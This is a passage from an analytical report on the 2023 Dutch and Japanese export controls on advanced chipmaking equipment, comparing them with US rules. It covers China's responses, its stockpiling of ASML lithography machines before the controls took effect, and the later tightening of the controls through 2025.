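Schreinemacher had warned parliament that no one had yet used the new Article 10 and that most member states had no direct reason to copy controls on machines their firms did not make. The Commission published its first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023, seven weeks after the Dutch controls took effect. According to ESU's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*, the compilation contained only the Dutch list and a Spanish one.

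The white paper describes the loophole this leaves. A national list applies to goods leaving the EU, so a company could sell a controlled item to a buyer in a member state without that control, and the buyer could export it from there. The EU regulation lets a member state require a licence for the first transfer if the seller knows that the goods will go on to a destination outside the EU, but the Dutch regulation covered only exports out of the EU.

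The loophole was less serious for lithography machines than for smaller goods. In written answers to a member of parliament on 11 April, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023), the minister said that buyers cannot simply reinstall these systems elsewhere, because they are too large and complex and Dutch staff always have to help set them up.

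Other countries did little to extend the coverage. The July 2026 edition of the EU's compilation of national control lists had three contributors, the Netherlands, Spain and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Spain's list includes chip manufacturing and inspection equipment, and Finland's covers advanced chips and computers.

### What the Dutch regulation covered

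Schreinemacher signed the regulation on 23 June 2023. It appeared a week later as the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) and took effect on 1 September. It required a licence for six kinds of equipment, along with the software, technology and specially designed parts that go with them:

- lithography machines that meet two tests, for resolution and alignment;
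- pellicles for EUV lithography, the thin membranes that keep dust off the photomask;
- equipment for making those pellicles;
- atomic-layer deposition tools for the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches;
- tools that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or below;
- plasma deposition tools that fill gaps less than 25 nm wide between metal lines with insulating material, without leaving holes.

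The lithography entry brought in immersion machines by changing one number. It kept Wassenaar's 45 nm limit, which the best immersion machine had narrowly escaped at about 50 nm, but reduced the factor in the formula for feature size from 0.35 to 0.25:

$0.25 \times 193 \div 1.35 \approx 36$ nm.

The same machine now falls well inside the control. A dry ArF machine does not, because its aperture cannot exceed 1, the refractive index of air. The lowest figure it can reach is

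$0.25 \times 193 \div 1 \approx 48$ nm.

The new factor therefore separated immersion machines from dry ones, which is where CSIS had expected the governments to draw the line.

The alignment test narrowed the control to the newest immersion machines. It measures dedicated chuck overlay, which is how accurately a machine can place a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. This accuracy matters for multi-patterning, where each exposure has to fit between the lines of the previous one. The regulation set the limit at 1.50 nm, so an immersion machine with an overlay of 2 nm needed no licence, even though it met the resolution test.

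The government expected the rule to produce 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards. It put the one-off cost to companies at €188,000 to €334,000. These figures cover only paperwork, not lost sales, but they show how few exporters and products the control was meant to reach.

### Japan's amendment

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced its controls on 31 March 2023 and invited public comment on the draft. It adopted the final text on 23 May, a date the European Commission's white paper confirms, and the controls took effect on 23 July.

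Japan's authority came from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. An export control order under the Act lists the controlled goods, and a ministerial ordinance under that order specifies them in technical detail. METI amended only the ordinance. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls on Semiconductor Equipment* explains that Japan justified the change by the Act's general purpose, which includes maintaining peace and security in Japan and internationally. Japanese controls usually follow Wassenaar, as Dutch ones do, but the law does not limit the government to what Wassenaar has agreed.

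The amendment covered 23 types of equipment. CSIS names these main groups:

- lithography steppers and scanners at the level of ArF machines or better;
- deposition tools, and tools for growing crystalline layers;
- etching tools;
- cleaning tools;
- heat treatment tools;
- equipment for coating and inspecting photomasks.

Japan's controls covered a much wider range than the Dutch list, as one would expect from a country whose companies make most kinds of chipmaking equipment. They affected products of Nikon, Tokyo Electron and Screen Holdings, among others. But the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, argued that they would have little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. He also promised more public money for Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, in line with a policy that gives equal weight to promoting and protecting an industry.

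### Where the months went

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department broad authority to go beyond the Wassenaar list. The department had used that authority to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The Netherlands and Japan consulted before putting their rules into force.

In the Netherlands, the longest step was the period of about fifteen weeks between the March letter and the signature in June. Officials had to write the thresholds, and Schreinemacher said they were also working closely with companies and in intensive contact with the Commission and other member states. The published documents do not show how much time each activity took. At least some of the European consultation was voluntary, since Article 9 required only a notification afterwards. The government wanted support for its list and hoped other states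 would adopt it. The Dutch advisory board on regulatory burden chose not to give a formal opinion because the burden was so small, which removed a possible source of delay.

Japan published a draft about nine weeks after the January understanding, then took less than eight more weeks to collect comments and adopt the final text. It announced its controls later than the Netherlands but finished them sooner, even though its list was longer.

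Both governments then gave exporters about two months' notice. The Dutch explanatory note says the start date took account of the minimum period between publication and entry into force. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher presented the notice as a benefit to the companies, which would have "the time they need to adapt to the new rules". The companies could also keep shipping the listed machines without a licence until the rules took effect.

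The notice period is the easiest delay to measure because the legal text was already complete. If the rules had taken effect on publication, Japan's would have applied from late May and the Dutch ones from 30 June. The two governments spent the remaining months on drafting and consultation, which would have been riskier to cut. A badly written threshold can miss the intended machine or catch thousands of harmless ones, and consultation helps prevent this because companies know their products better than officials do.

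### How the three rules differed

The Dutch and Japanese rules were most like the American one in the kinds of machine they covered and least like it in what else they restricted. The table compares the first round of controls.

| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment listed | 11 types | 23 types | 6 types |
| Destinations | China | All | All outside the EU |
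| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | No presumption of denial | Case-by-case review |
| Unlisted items for advanced chip factories | Licence required | No equivalent control | No equivalent control |
| Items for Chinese toolmakers | Licence required | No equivalent control | No equivalent control |
| Support and servicing by the country's own nationals | Licence required, even for foreign equipment | No equivalent control | No equivalent control |

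The number of types is a poor measure of strictness, because one entry can cover a whole product line and another a single specialised tool. The other rows matter more. In Senate testimony in February 2023, Kevin Wolf, a former US official responsible for export controls, predicted most of the gaps. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* quotes him as saying that the allies would not restrict their citizens' support for advanced chip production in China, adopt controls like those of the Entity List, or have controls specific to the production of chipmaking equipment in China. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore still supply things that their American competitors could not.

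#### End uses and buyers

The Netherlands and Japan had not adopted the part of the American rule that required a licence for unlisted goods when the supplier knew a Chinese company would use them to build chipmaking machines. For example, if a Chinese company wanted unlisted vacuum pumps to build its own etching machines, an American supplier that knew the purpose needed a licence, but a Japanese supplier needed one only if it had reason to suspect a connection with weapons.

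The allies' laws explain some of this. CSIS found that their end-use controls apply only to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, apart from the EU's untested provision on surveillance technology. Japan's list of foreign buyers covers only those involved in such weapons or certain military uses. EU countries have no such list and would have to use sanctions to target a particular company.

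The buyer and the purpose mattered once a machine was on the Dutch list. An applicant had to name the end user, and officials could ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer planned to use the machine. They could refuse a licence for an advanced plant and grant one for an older plant. But they had no such choice over a machine outside the thresholds.

#### Nationals and servicing

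The US government restricted servicing by US nationals under a new interpretation of an old power, telling Americans that supporting advanced chip production in China could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. The Netherlands and Japan did not interpret their own laws this way.

The Dutch controls covered only some servicing. In her April answers to Eppink, Schreinemacher said that Dutch staff's work setting up the machines required export licences. The regulation supports this in part, because it covers specially designed parts, software, and the technology necessary to use a listed machine. Sending a controlled part to China, or explaining how to operate the system, could therefore require a licence. But the regulation has no general restriction on repair work. EU law covers technical assistance mainly when it may contribute to the weapons and military uses in Article 4. Member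 states may extend that control to unlisted items, but only for the same uses.

This mattered for machines already in Chinese factories, because a ban on servicing gradually makes the machines less productive. The Netherlands could slow some repairs by refusing licences for parts, but only for types of machine on its list.

#### Licensing and reach

The Dutch government promised to assess every application on its merits. When Eppink asked whether a clear dividing line would work better, Schreinemacher replied that the risk of an undesirable end use could differ between transactions with the same country. A&O Shearman nevertheless expected the Dutch to refuse licences for China. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial either. Both governments kept the option of approving sales that the United States would normally have refused, and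 outsiders could not tell from the published rules how often they would use it.

The allied controls also had no counterpart to the foreign direct product rule. CSIS warns that without one, companies can move production abroad, citing Japan's 2019 decision to require individual licences for certain chip materials going to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. The example applies less to lithography machines, whose production would be far harder to move because they depend on thousands of specialised parts. The Dutch regulation also required a licence to export the technology for producing the listed machines.

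The Netherlands and Japan went further than the United States in one respect, by requiring a licence for shipments to any destination (outside the EU, in the Dutch case) and not only to China. Officials could therefore check a sale to a third country before the machine left.

### Why neither ally named China

Both governments denied singling out a country. Nishimura said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind", and Schreinemacher told Eppink that Dutch export policy was country-neutral. In her March letter, she mentioned talks with "international partners" but did not name the United States or Japan as parties to any agreement.

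The law only partly explains this. Under its founding document, the Wassenaar Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and CSIS reports that American allies generally lack controls that apply to a whole country. But Article 9 of the EU regulation allows licence requirements for exports to "all or certain destinations", so the Dutch government could apparently have written a control for China alone and decided against it.

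CSIS thinks both governments probably wanted to reduce the risk of retaliation, which would fit their secrecy in January. Neutral wording let a minister tell Chinese officials that the rule was about a technology, and it let both governments avoid acknowledging a joint plan. The wording may also have given them some protection at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where China was already attacking the American controls as discriminatory. The Commission noted that it would have to defend any EU member's national control that another country challenged there.

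The wording caused the two governments few problems. Requiring a licence for every destination added paperwork for sales to Taiwan or South Korea, but the Dutch expected only about 20 applications a year. Officials could approve those sales and refuse sales to China. The Chinese government understood that it was the target, and by April the Dutch were discussing the measures with it directly.

### How China responded in 2023

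Of China's responses, its warnings to the Dutch and Japanese governments are the most firmly tied to the allied rules. After the March letter, China formally complained to the Netherlands and asked it not to follow other countries' "abuse of export control measures". On 20 March its ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that the decision would "not be without consequences", but declined to speculate about what they might be. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning threatened both countries with retaliation, according to CSIS. Days after Japan's announcement, Chinese foreign minister Qin Gang raised China's objections with his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, in Beijing.

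The Dutch reply was mild. In *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, Schreinemacher (2023) told parliament on 21 April that the ambassador was responsible for his own words and that the government raised concerns about respectful communication when necessary. She added that trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021 and that the Netherlands would keep explaining its reasons to China. Neither ally withdrew or postponed its controls.

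China filed its WTO complaint by requesting consultations with the United States in December 2022, before the three governments had reached their understanding, so the complaint cannot have been a response to the allied rules. China extended its argument to the three-country arrangement in April 2023, when its officials told the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods that members should watch the arrangement more closely and called on the three governments to notify the WTO of their plans.

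It is less clear whether China's review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, was a response to the allied controls. China's internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review of the company on 31 March, the day of Japan's announcement, and in May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. CSIS lists the review and China's refusal to approve mergers of American chip companies among China's responses to the allied controls. But both measures hurt American firms, and China already had plenty of reasons to retaliate against the United States alone, so the shared date may be a coincidence.

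On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch regulation appeared in the gazette, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need a licence. Gallium is used mainly in specialised chips, and germanium is used in chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses. The timing makes a connection with the Dutch rule plausible but does not prove it, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) called the measures "potentially related". China had known since March that the Dutch text was coming, and it could also have been responding to Japan's controls, which were about to take effect, or to the American ones, which were still in force. The licence requirement applied to every foreign buyer, not only Dutch ones. Like the Dutch and Japanese rules, it covered specific products and left officials to decide who could have them.

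## What China bought before and after the controls took effect

China's protests did not change the Dutch or Japanese rules, but its chipmakers had most of 2023 to buy machines before the rules could stop them. In September 2023, the month the Dutch controls took effect, China imported $1.3 billion of lithography machines from the Netherlands, almost twenty times as much as a year earlier.

### Imports month by month

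The figures below come from Chinese customs data. The 2023 figures appeared mainly in two South China Morning Post articles, *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* and *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*, and the early 2024 figures in a TrendForce report (2024). Amounts marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes in these reports.

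| Month | Lithography machines from the Netherlands | Change on a year earlier | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | about $107 million | | |
| February 2023 | about $189 million | | |
| July 2023 | | +1,677% | |
| August 2023 | | +343% | |
| September 2023 | $1.3 billion | +1,850% | |
| October 2023 | $672.5 million | | 21 |
| November 2023 | $762.7 million | +1,050% | 16 |
| December 2023 | about $1.1 billion | | |
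| January 2024 | $666 million | +522% | 20 |
| February 2024 | $390 million | +106% | 12 |

The percentages are so high partly because imports were so low a year earlier. By the same arithmetic, China imported about $66 million worth in each of September and November 2022, less than the price of one top immersion machine. Still, imports in the last four months of 2023 totaled almost $3.9 billion, an amount that would have taken nearly five years to reach at the late-2022 rate.

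The mix of machines also shifted towards more advanced models. The average Dutch machine cost $32 million in October and nearly $48 million in November. Japan sent 15 lithography machines in November. All non-Dutch lithography machines that month cost $54 million in total, so the Japanese ones averaged at most $3.6 million each, and nearly all of them must have been simple older models. Japan's controls on its better machines had applied since July.

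Imports of other equipment rose less steeply. TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) reports that imports from the Netherlands grew more than sixfold in the third quarter, those from Japan by about 40 percent, and those from the United States by 20 percent. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* puts China's imports of chipmaking equipment for the whole year at $27.4 billion, which was 46 percent, or about $8.7 billion, more than in 2022.

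### China's share of the toolmakers' sales

Company figures show the same rise and how long it lasted. The shares by value for 2022 and 2023 come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, and the other figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

| China's share of ASML's sales | By value | Immersion machines, by number | All lithography machines, by number |
|---|---|---|---|
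| 2022 | 15% | 26% | 29% |
| 2023 | 29% | 45% | 44% |
| 2024 | 36% | 70% | 59% |

The shares by value are not exactly comparable across years, because those for 2022 and 2023 leave out servicing. The shares by value are lower than the shares by number because ASML never ships its most expensive product, the EUV machine, to China.

China's share of ASML's sales peaked a year after the Dutch controls took effect. The share was 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025. In October, ASML (2025) still described its Chinese business that year as very strong but warned of a significant decline in 2026. Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that the company expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales. In July 2026 ASML raised its company-wide sales forecast but kept the Chinese share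 at about 20 percent, which implies higher sales to China than it had previously expected. Eastmoney's *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (2026) reports that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from domestic makers of logic chips.

The other toolmakers also came to depend more on China. The country provided 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of Applied Materials' in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The House committee's figures for Lam Research imply that China's share of its revenue rose from about 26 percent in its 2023 financial year to 42 percent in 2024. The five largest toolmakers together sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, up from about $23 billion in 2022, and China's share of their revenue rose from about 25 to 39 percent.

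### Why shipments rose after the understanding

ASML's sales to China were concentrated in the second half of 2023, after the Dutch government published its export control thresholds on 30 June. China's share of the company's machine sales was 8 percent in the first quarter, 24 percent in the second, 46 percent in the third and 39 percent in the fourth. Given the company's quarterly revenue, these shares amount to roughly €1.7 billion in the first half of the year and €4.7 billion in the second.

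Buyers appear to have hurried to get their machines before the controls took effect. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), described a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". Later remarks by the sellers support him. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Gregory Allen of CSIS took this to mean that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

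ASML gave a different explanation in its annual report for 2023. It wrote that Chinese customers had received significantly fewer machines than they had ordered in the previous two years, because worldwide demand exceeded what the company could build. In 2023 customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, which freed machines for the Chinese orders. This explanation is plausible, since a chipmaker that ordered only after the January understanding would have joined a long queue. It also means some of the increase would have happened without any controls.

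The two explanations overlap, because the old orders may also have been precautionary. In April 2018 the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken American sanctions, from buying American chips, which nearly bankrupted it. According to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Chinese companies then began stockpiling chips and chipmaking equipment well beyond what they needed. Equipment executives called these purchases "non-market demand".

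Much of the buying was for factories the controls did not target. ASML said its Chinese orders were for "mature and mid-critical" chips, meaning older chips and those a step below the most advanced. The Dutch list left out the NXT:1980i, an immersion machine with less accurate alignment than the newest models. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the two most advanced models fell to zero. Its buyers said they wanted it for older chips, but the House committee points out that it can also make 7 nm chips. The 2023 controls never applied to this machine, so stockpiling ahead of them cannot explain the 2024 orders, but some buyers probably expected it to be controlled next.

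### The licence that ran to the end of 2023

From 1 September 2023, the Dutch controls required a licence to export ASML's best immersion machines. The government had granted ASML a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i during 2023, so the company had four more months to deliver them, on top of the two months' notice that every exporter received.

Shortly before the licence ran out, the Dutch government withdrew part of it. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, says the withdrawal affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change its 2023 results. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), citing Bloomberg, attributes the decision to American pressure and puts the price of these machines at €80–90 million each. The revocation probably stopped only the last few deliveries.

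ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, then told investors to expect no licences in 2024 for the NXT:2000i or anything more advanced, according to the Global Times. Shipments of these machines to China therefore ended on 1 January 2024, 339 days after the understanding and 451 days after the American rule of October 2022. The Dutch controls officially began four months earlier, in September, so counting to that date understates how long the process took.

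The United States also licensed some equipment exports. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but the presumption of denial applied only to items needed exclusively for the most advanced production. The House committee examined two toolmakers' applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and late 2024. Officials approved 149 of the 262 and refused 27. The approved items were probably for older chips.

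### Estimating the extra machines

The customs and company figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra lithography equipment China received from ASML between October 2022 and January 2024. The estimate uses ASML's 2022 sales as the baseline.

1. ASML (2024) reported machine sales, without servicing, of €15.4 billion in 2022 and €21.9 billion in 2023. China's shares of 15 and 29 percent come to €2.3 billion and €6.4 billion, so 2023 exceeded the earlier rate by about €4.1 billion.
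2. China imported $666 million worth in January 2024, or about €610 million at $1.09 to the euro. The earlier rate was about €190 million a month, which leaves about €420 million extra.
3. The last quarter of 2022 adds nothing, because imports were low at the time.

The total is about €4.5 billion. Some machines may be counted twice, if ASML booked the sale in December and they cleared Chinese customs in January. The baseline is a larger problem, because ASML's sales were growing everywhere and Chinese customers had been short of machines in 2022. If the baseline assumes that China kept its 15 percent share of ASML's larger total sales, the extra is about €3.4 billion.

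The same method gives an estimate of how many machines China bought. ASML sold 345 lithography machines in 2022 and 449 in 2023, including used ones, and China's shares of 29 and 44 percent give about 100 and 198. If ASML sold 81 immersion machines in 2022, as it had in 2021, and those sales then grew in step with its other machines, China took about 21 in 2022 and 47 in 2023, or 26 more. That is probably too low, since demand for DUV machines was especially strong in 2023.

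China could have bought most of this equipment under the new rules too, so the delay mattered for the models that the Dutch government later refused to license. ASML said the restrictions would affect 10–15 percent of its sales to China. That share of its 2023 sales there is €640–950 million, or 7 to 12 machines at €80–90 million each. The actual number could be higher, because ASML had reason to play down the effect and the customs totals are large enough to include more machines. The $1.3 billion that China spent in September alone could have paid for about 14.

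Even ten such machines would add substantial capacity. A 7 nm wafer has about a dozen critical layers, each needing two to four exposures, for a total of about 36. A machine that exposed 200 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day would make 4,000 exposures a day, enough for about 110 finished wafers. Ten machines could therefore handle about 33,000 wafers a month, if the factory had all the other tools it needed and used these machines only for those layers.

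### Huawei's phone and China's AI chips

In August 2023 Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Chinese state media declared that American sanctions had failed, according to CSIS, and the phone raised doubts in Washington about the whole policy. But the phone came out before most of that year's machine deliveries, and SMIC had already sold 7 nm chips in 2022, so most of the machines used to make the processor must have reached China before the three governments agreed on anything. The phone is therefore better evidence of the harm done by leaving immersion machines uncontrolled until 2023 than of any failure of the controls that followed.

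The chip was also less of an advance for Huawei than the headlines suggested. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 testimony to a Senate committee, Allen (2025) recalls that Huawei launched a 7 nm phone processor in August 2018, only weeks after Apple. TSMC made that processor in Taiwan until American rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Five years after the 2018 launch, Huawei was back at the same node with a Chinese manufacturer. Allen also told the senators that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years. Estimates of the cost of a 5 nm process at SMIC suggest that it has gone somewhat further, but with poor yields.

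For AI chips, the main evidence is the output of Huawei's Ascend series. The House committee collected estimates for 2025:

- The US government expected no more than 200,000.
- Press reports put the figure at the equivalent of 250,000 of the most powerful model, the Ascend 910C.
- One outside analysis estimated 800,000, thanks to a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. It expected a fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce.

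American companies were expected to produce and deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them two to four times as powerful as the 910C. Huawei's output was therefore 1–6 percent of the American figure by number of chips. IAPS puts China's domestic AI chip production in 2026 at 1–2 percent of American companies' output.

Chinese chips sell much better in their home market. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that they would take 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026, and reports that at least nine Chinese companies had each passed 10,000 shipments or orders. Chinese chips could reach that share even with low output, because American controls limit what Chinese buyers can get from abroad and the Chinese government discourages them from buying American chips.

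### Have the controls set China back?

IAPS calls the equipment controls highly effective and cites the gap in AI chip production. The House committee, which wanted much tighter rules, also found that they had some success. SMIC's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since 2020, while China gained market share in older chips, for which it could still buy machines freely. This contrast is good evidence that the controls had an effect, because the same industry, with the same subsidies, grew much faster where they were weaker.

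It is harder to say how much of the gap the 2023 controls caused. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits the number of finished AI chips. To get past 7 nm economically, SMIC most needs EUV machines, which the Netherlands had already withheld in 2019. Allen thinks that with these machines Chinese chipmakers might now be at or near parity with the world's leaders. If he is right, the early refusal of EUV machines, which China never received, did more to hold China back than the later control on machines it already had in quantity.

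#### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Critics say the controls gave China the motive to build its own machines. According to *China's Localization Drive*, which has the most recent figures, Chinese toolmakers held only about 10–15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, beating the government's 30 percent target, and reached 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition.

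Allen replies that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before 2022. A government roadmap from September 2015 set targets for Chinese equipment: half of the machines for 90–32 nm production by 2020, a domestic immersion machine by 2025 and a domestic EUV machine by 2030. The state's main chip investment fund started with $21 billion in 2014 and received another $35 billion in 2019. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. A senior American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's efforts were "already an eleven" before October 2022.

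The older targets show that the ambition was not new, but the controls may still have helped China to achieve it. For years Chinese chipmakers had resisted pressure to buy domestic tools because foreign ones were better. The risk of losing foreign supplies gave them a reason to reconsider. In 2019 YMTC, China's main maker of NAND memory, put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but the ZTE affair had made its managers fear them. The threat of controls can therefore be enough to encourage substitution, and a long public negotiation over new controls may have the same effect while foreign machines are still on sale.

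Stockpiling may also explain some of the jump in domestic suppliers' market share. Their share of total purchases fell when Chinese factories rushed to import machines in 2023, then rose again when imports slowed. In addition, the figures for different years come from different estimates. But these factors are unlikely to explain all of a ten-percentage-point rise in one year, and the critics are probably right that the controls led Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers to work more closely together.

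They have had much less effect in lithography. *China's Localization Drive* reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine, with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. A prototype is still far from a product that runs reliably in a factory, and as of October 2025 China had not produced a commercially viable immersion machine either, although the 2015 roadmap had called for one by 2025. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Around the same time Dassen warned that a proposed US law to tighten the controls would speed up Chinese development. Both can be true if Chinese factories have little reason to help a local supplier while they can buy from ASML. Both statements also serve ASML's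 commercial interest in continuing to sell to China.

Comparison with the solar industry weakens the critics' case further. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Allen argues from this that free access to foreign technology does not stop China from replacing it, though he does not claim that controls would have prevented China's dominance in solar. The 2022 controls also made replacement harder by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from American components and advice. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers has grown very quickly since 2015, but somewhat less quickly since 2021, so the controls do not appear to have set off a boom.

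#### Did they cost allied companies sales?

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS report by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, argues that Chinese chipmakers are "designing out" American tools, replacing them with Chinese, Japanese or European ones because they no longer trust American suppliers. Applied Materials, which has an interest in the conclusion, helped pay for the report. American sales in China were still rising, but companies told the researchers that sales would have risen much faster without this substitution.

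According to the House committee's data, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions at the time of sale fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. That drop of about $1 billion was small compared with the growth in the five toolmakers' total sales to China, which rose by about $15 billion over the same period. In 2024, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to restricted Chinese companies and ASML sold $2.98 billion.

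Toolmakers can also sometimes replace lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere. Dassen told analysts in 2024 that ASML bases its forecasts on how many wafers the world needs, wherever the factories are. Events since then fit his account. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML had record revenue because demand for AI chips had filled its order book, even though China's share of its sales had fallen well below the 2024 level. The controls would have cost the toolmakers more if demand elsewhere had been weaker.

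American workers may have lost more than American shareholders. Allen found that the three US toolmakers' equipment sales in China were 1.6 times US exports of such equipment in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The companies had expanded their factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, at first partly because some earlier US controls applied only to goods shipped from the United States.

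## The second round of controls, October 2023 to spring 2025

The Dutch controls of September 2023 left out the NXT:1980i, an immersion machine good enough to make 7 nm chips, and the similar NXT:1970i. Less than seven weeks after the Dutch controls took effect, the United States announced that it would require US licenses for some sales of these machines. By the end of spring 2025, all three governments had tightened their rules twice more.

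| Announced | Government | Main additions for chipmaking equipment | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | United States | Older immersion machines; more etching, deposition and cleaning tools | 17 November 2023 |
| April 2024 | Japan | Electron microscopes for examining chips; technology for a new type of transistor | September 2024 |
| 6 September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 7 September 2024 |
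| 2 December 2024 | United States | 24 types of equipment; new foreign direct product rules | 2 December 2024, with most compliance dates on 31 December |
| January 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment | 1 April 2025 |
| January 2025 | Japan | Further chipmaking and quantum items | Late May 2025 |

### How Washington came to license Dutch machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, sorts immersion machines into two bands by overlay, the measure of alignment that the Dutch had used. One band covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which already needed a Dutch licence. The other covers machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, which were not on the Dutch list.

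Adding ASML's machines to the American list did not by itself bring its exports under US rules, because their American content fell below the 25 percent de minimis threshold. The Bureau therefore cut the threshold to zero for machines in the 1.50–2.4 nm band if they would be used to develop or make advanced chips. Any controlled American part, however cheap, then brought such a machine under US licensing. The Bureau kept the 25 percent threshold for more accurate machines, presumably because the Dutch government was already licensing them.

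In early 2024, ASML needed an American licence, but not a Dutch one, to sell a 1980i to a Chinese factory that would use it to make 14 nm processors. It needed neither licence if the factory would use the machine to make 28 nm chips.

The United States exempted machines on the exporting country's own control list, so the Netherlands could end American licensing of the 1980i at any time by requiring its own export license for the machine.

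The rest of the rule widened the American list and corrected some of its mistakes. It extended the equipment controls from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Belarus. It also dropped an entry for tools that deposit thin layers of cobalt, after a company pointed out that the wording covered machines factories had used for more than a decade to make 65 nm chips.

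In 2015 the Bureau removed a control on one class of etching machine because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply such machines. In 2023 it added controls on much more precise etching machines, which it said were available only from Wassenaar members. In principle, this made them good candidates for a Wassenaar control, and the Bureau wrote that it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". Several companies had told it to get multilateral agreement first, but it replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait.

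### The Dutch take the licences back

The Dutch government used the exception almost eleven months later. On 6 September 2024 the trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that exports of the 1970i and 1980i would need a Dutch licence, and the requirement took effect the next day. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explained that the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for these two models. It already applied to the Dutch government for its newest immersion machines.

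ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024). The legal change was larger than that suggests, because the American requirement had depended on what the buyer would make, while the Dutch one applied to the machine regardless of its use. Even a factory that wanted a 1980i for 28 nm chips now needed the Dutch government's approval.

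That gave Dutch officials more sales to decide on and more discretion over each one. The Jordan Times quotes the government's promise to assess applications case by case, "so this is not an export ban". ASML's forecast makes sense only if the company expected officials to approve most sales to plants making older chips.

Klever said she had decided "for our safety", because technological developments had made exports of these machines riskier. The timing suggests a second motive. The security risk from the 1980i had been much the same in June 2023, when the Dutch government chose to leave it out of its controls, but the United States had since begun licensing its export. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* describes questions in the Dutch parliament about sovereignty after the American rule. XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools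 from US* reproduces a Reuters story that calls the change a practical move that should ease tension between the two governments.

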